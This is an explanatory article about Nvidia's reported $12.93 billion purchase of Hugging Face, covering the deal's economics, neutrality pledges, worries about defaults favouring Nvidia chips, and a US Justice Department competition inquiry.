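Nvidia was already an investor in Hugging Face, having taken part in the 2023 funding round that valued the company at $4.5 billion. In *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*, Forlini (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Hugging Face turned down another $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because the founders wanted to keep the site independent. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, would not confirm that offer. He said the company had refused many takeover bids before deciding that Nvidia would be "the perfect home".

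The price is roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is only about 13 days of Nvidia's revenue at the average rate of the last four quarters, so Nvidia can wait for a return. But unless Hugging Face's own business grows enormously, the purchase has to pay off through chip sales. At Nvidia's usual margin of 75%, covering the price would take about $17 billion in additional sales.

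Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), thinks the purchase is meant to protect those sales. He estimates that seven companies account for about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. He argues that more competition among models and cloud services would lower their prices and leave more of the money for chipmakers.

Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told Axios that the purchase would also let Nvidia see which models and datasets were gaining users weeks before the news reached the press. Ynetnews' *Nvidia's next AI play* makes a similar point about robotics, since Hugging Face also hosts robot software and data. Hugging Face develops LeRobot, a free library for training robot policies, which works with models from several developers, including Nvidia.

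For Nvidia, this could solve the problem with download counts. If a company's Hugging Face account downloaded GR00T in March and the company ordered 500 Jetsons in October, Nvidia could match the download to the order and get a much better idea of what its free model achieved. It could also see which companies downloaded π0.5 instead and send them a salesperson. Privacy rules and Hugging Face's own promises may limit such matching, and many users don't register under a company's name.

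### What the pledge leaves open

Huang promised that Nvidia's chips "will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". He also promised that the site would keep supporting models from every developer and would work on other companies' clouds and chips. Delangue told CNBC that he wants to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team" (quoted in Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*).

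The pledge covers what developers may use, but not which models the site lists first or where it sends a request when a developer hasn't chosen a cloud service. Both could favour Nvidia without breaking the pledge. An engineer looking for a fruit-packing policy might find GR00T at the top of the results, copy example code written for CUDA, and accept a suggested cloud service that runs on Nvidia's chips. She could choose something else at each step, but many people in a hurry take what the site offers.

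Eric Hartford, who makes an open model called Dolphin, worries most about Transformers, Hugging Face's library of code for running models. He told Forlini that it is "the gatekeeper for model releases". If a new model works on Nvidia's chips on the day of its release and on AMD's a month later, a company with a deadline will probably use Nvidia's. Hartford says Hugging Face already leans towards Nvidia because most of its users have Nvidia chips, and he worries that ownership would add a financial reason.

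Rough arithmetic supports his argument. Nvidia's revenue over the last four quarters was about $362 billion. If favouring its own chips on Hugging Face raised that by 0.1%, Nvidia would gain $362 million a year, more than twice Hugging Face's annual revenue. An independent Hugging Face that favoured Nvidia's chips would get none of that money and would risk losing customers who use AMD's.

Nvidia's answer is that it would lose more by driving developers away. Justin Boitano, its vice president of enterprise AI, told reporters that Hugging Face can grow only if developers trust it, so "we are incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral" (Fierce Network, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*). Delangue wants to reach 100 million users, which would be harder if Hugging Face drove away everyone who uses a rival's chips.

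That is a good reason for Nvidia to avoid anything blatant, but it is less reassuring about small delays and default settings, which most users would never notice.

Boitano also responded to the worry about rival hardware. According to analyst Zeus Kerravala in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026), Boitano argued that a model's weights are just numbers, which open programs such as vLLM and SGLang can already run on many makers' chips. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for robots, because developers use those programs mainly for language models. A robot policy like GR00T comes with its own code, and Nvidia's installation script for that code assumes CUDA.

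Delangue replied that nearly all of Hugging Face's software is open source, so unhappy users can "fork" it, or copy the code and develop their own version. Kerravala considers the threat of a fork stronger than any promise. That threat does protect Transformers, which AMD or a group of universities could take over if Nvidia neglected it. The site would be much harder to replace, because a copy of its code wouldn't include the 3 million models or the 18 million people who use them.

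Kerravala suggests watching whether instructions for rival chips stay as prominent as those for Nvidia's, and whether Hugging Face's team keeps the right to set the site's rules. Outsiders can easily check the instructions by comparing how soon new models work on each maker's chips before and after the purchase. The site's ranking of models is hard to check unless Hugging Face publishes its method.

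### The regulators' questions

Reuters reported on 28 October that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment.

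The two companies sell different things, so the purchase wouldn't remove a rival chipmaker. The concern is that Nvidia, as owner of the site where developers find models, could make competing chips or models harder to use. Delangue denies that the deal concentrates power. He told reporters that power now lies with companies selling access to closed models, and that a stronger Hugging Face would compete with them. He may be right about models, but the deal could still give Nvidia more power over how developers find and run them.

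The questions are part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip startup whose technology it licensed. They have also looked at its purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use their chips more efficiently, and SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers.

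Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD is the closest precedent for the Hugging Face purchase. Both times, AI specialists worried about access to open software, and Nvidia promised to keep the software open. How well SchedMD's software keeps working with other companies' chips will be a useful test of such promises.

The US Justice Department may never bring a case, and 鲍 points out that an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing. By 29 October the department had not publicly announced a "second request", a formal demand for documents that normally holds up a merger until the companies comply (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). France has its own antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

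The deal still needed regulators' approval on 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Delangue said the plan was going ahead despite Nvidia's recent changes of chief executive. Jensen Huang had left the post on 12 November and was back at work by 1 December.
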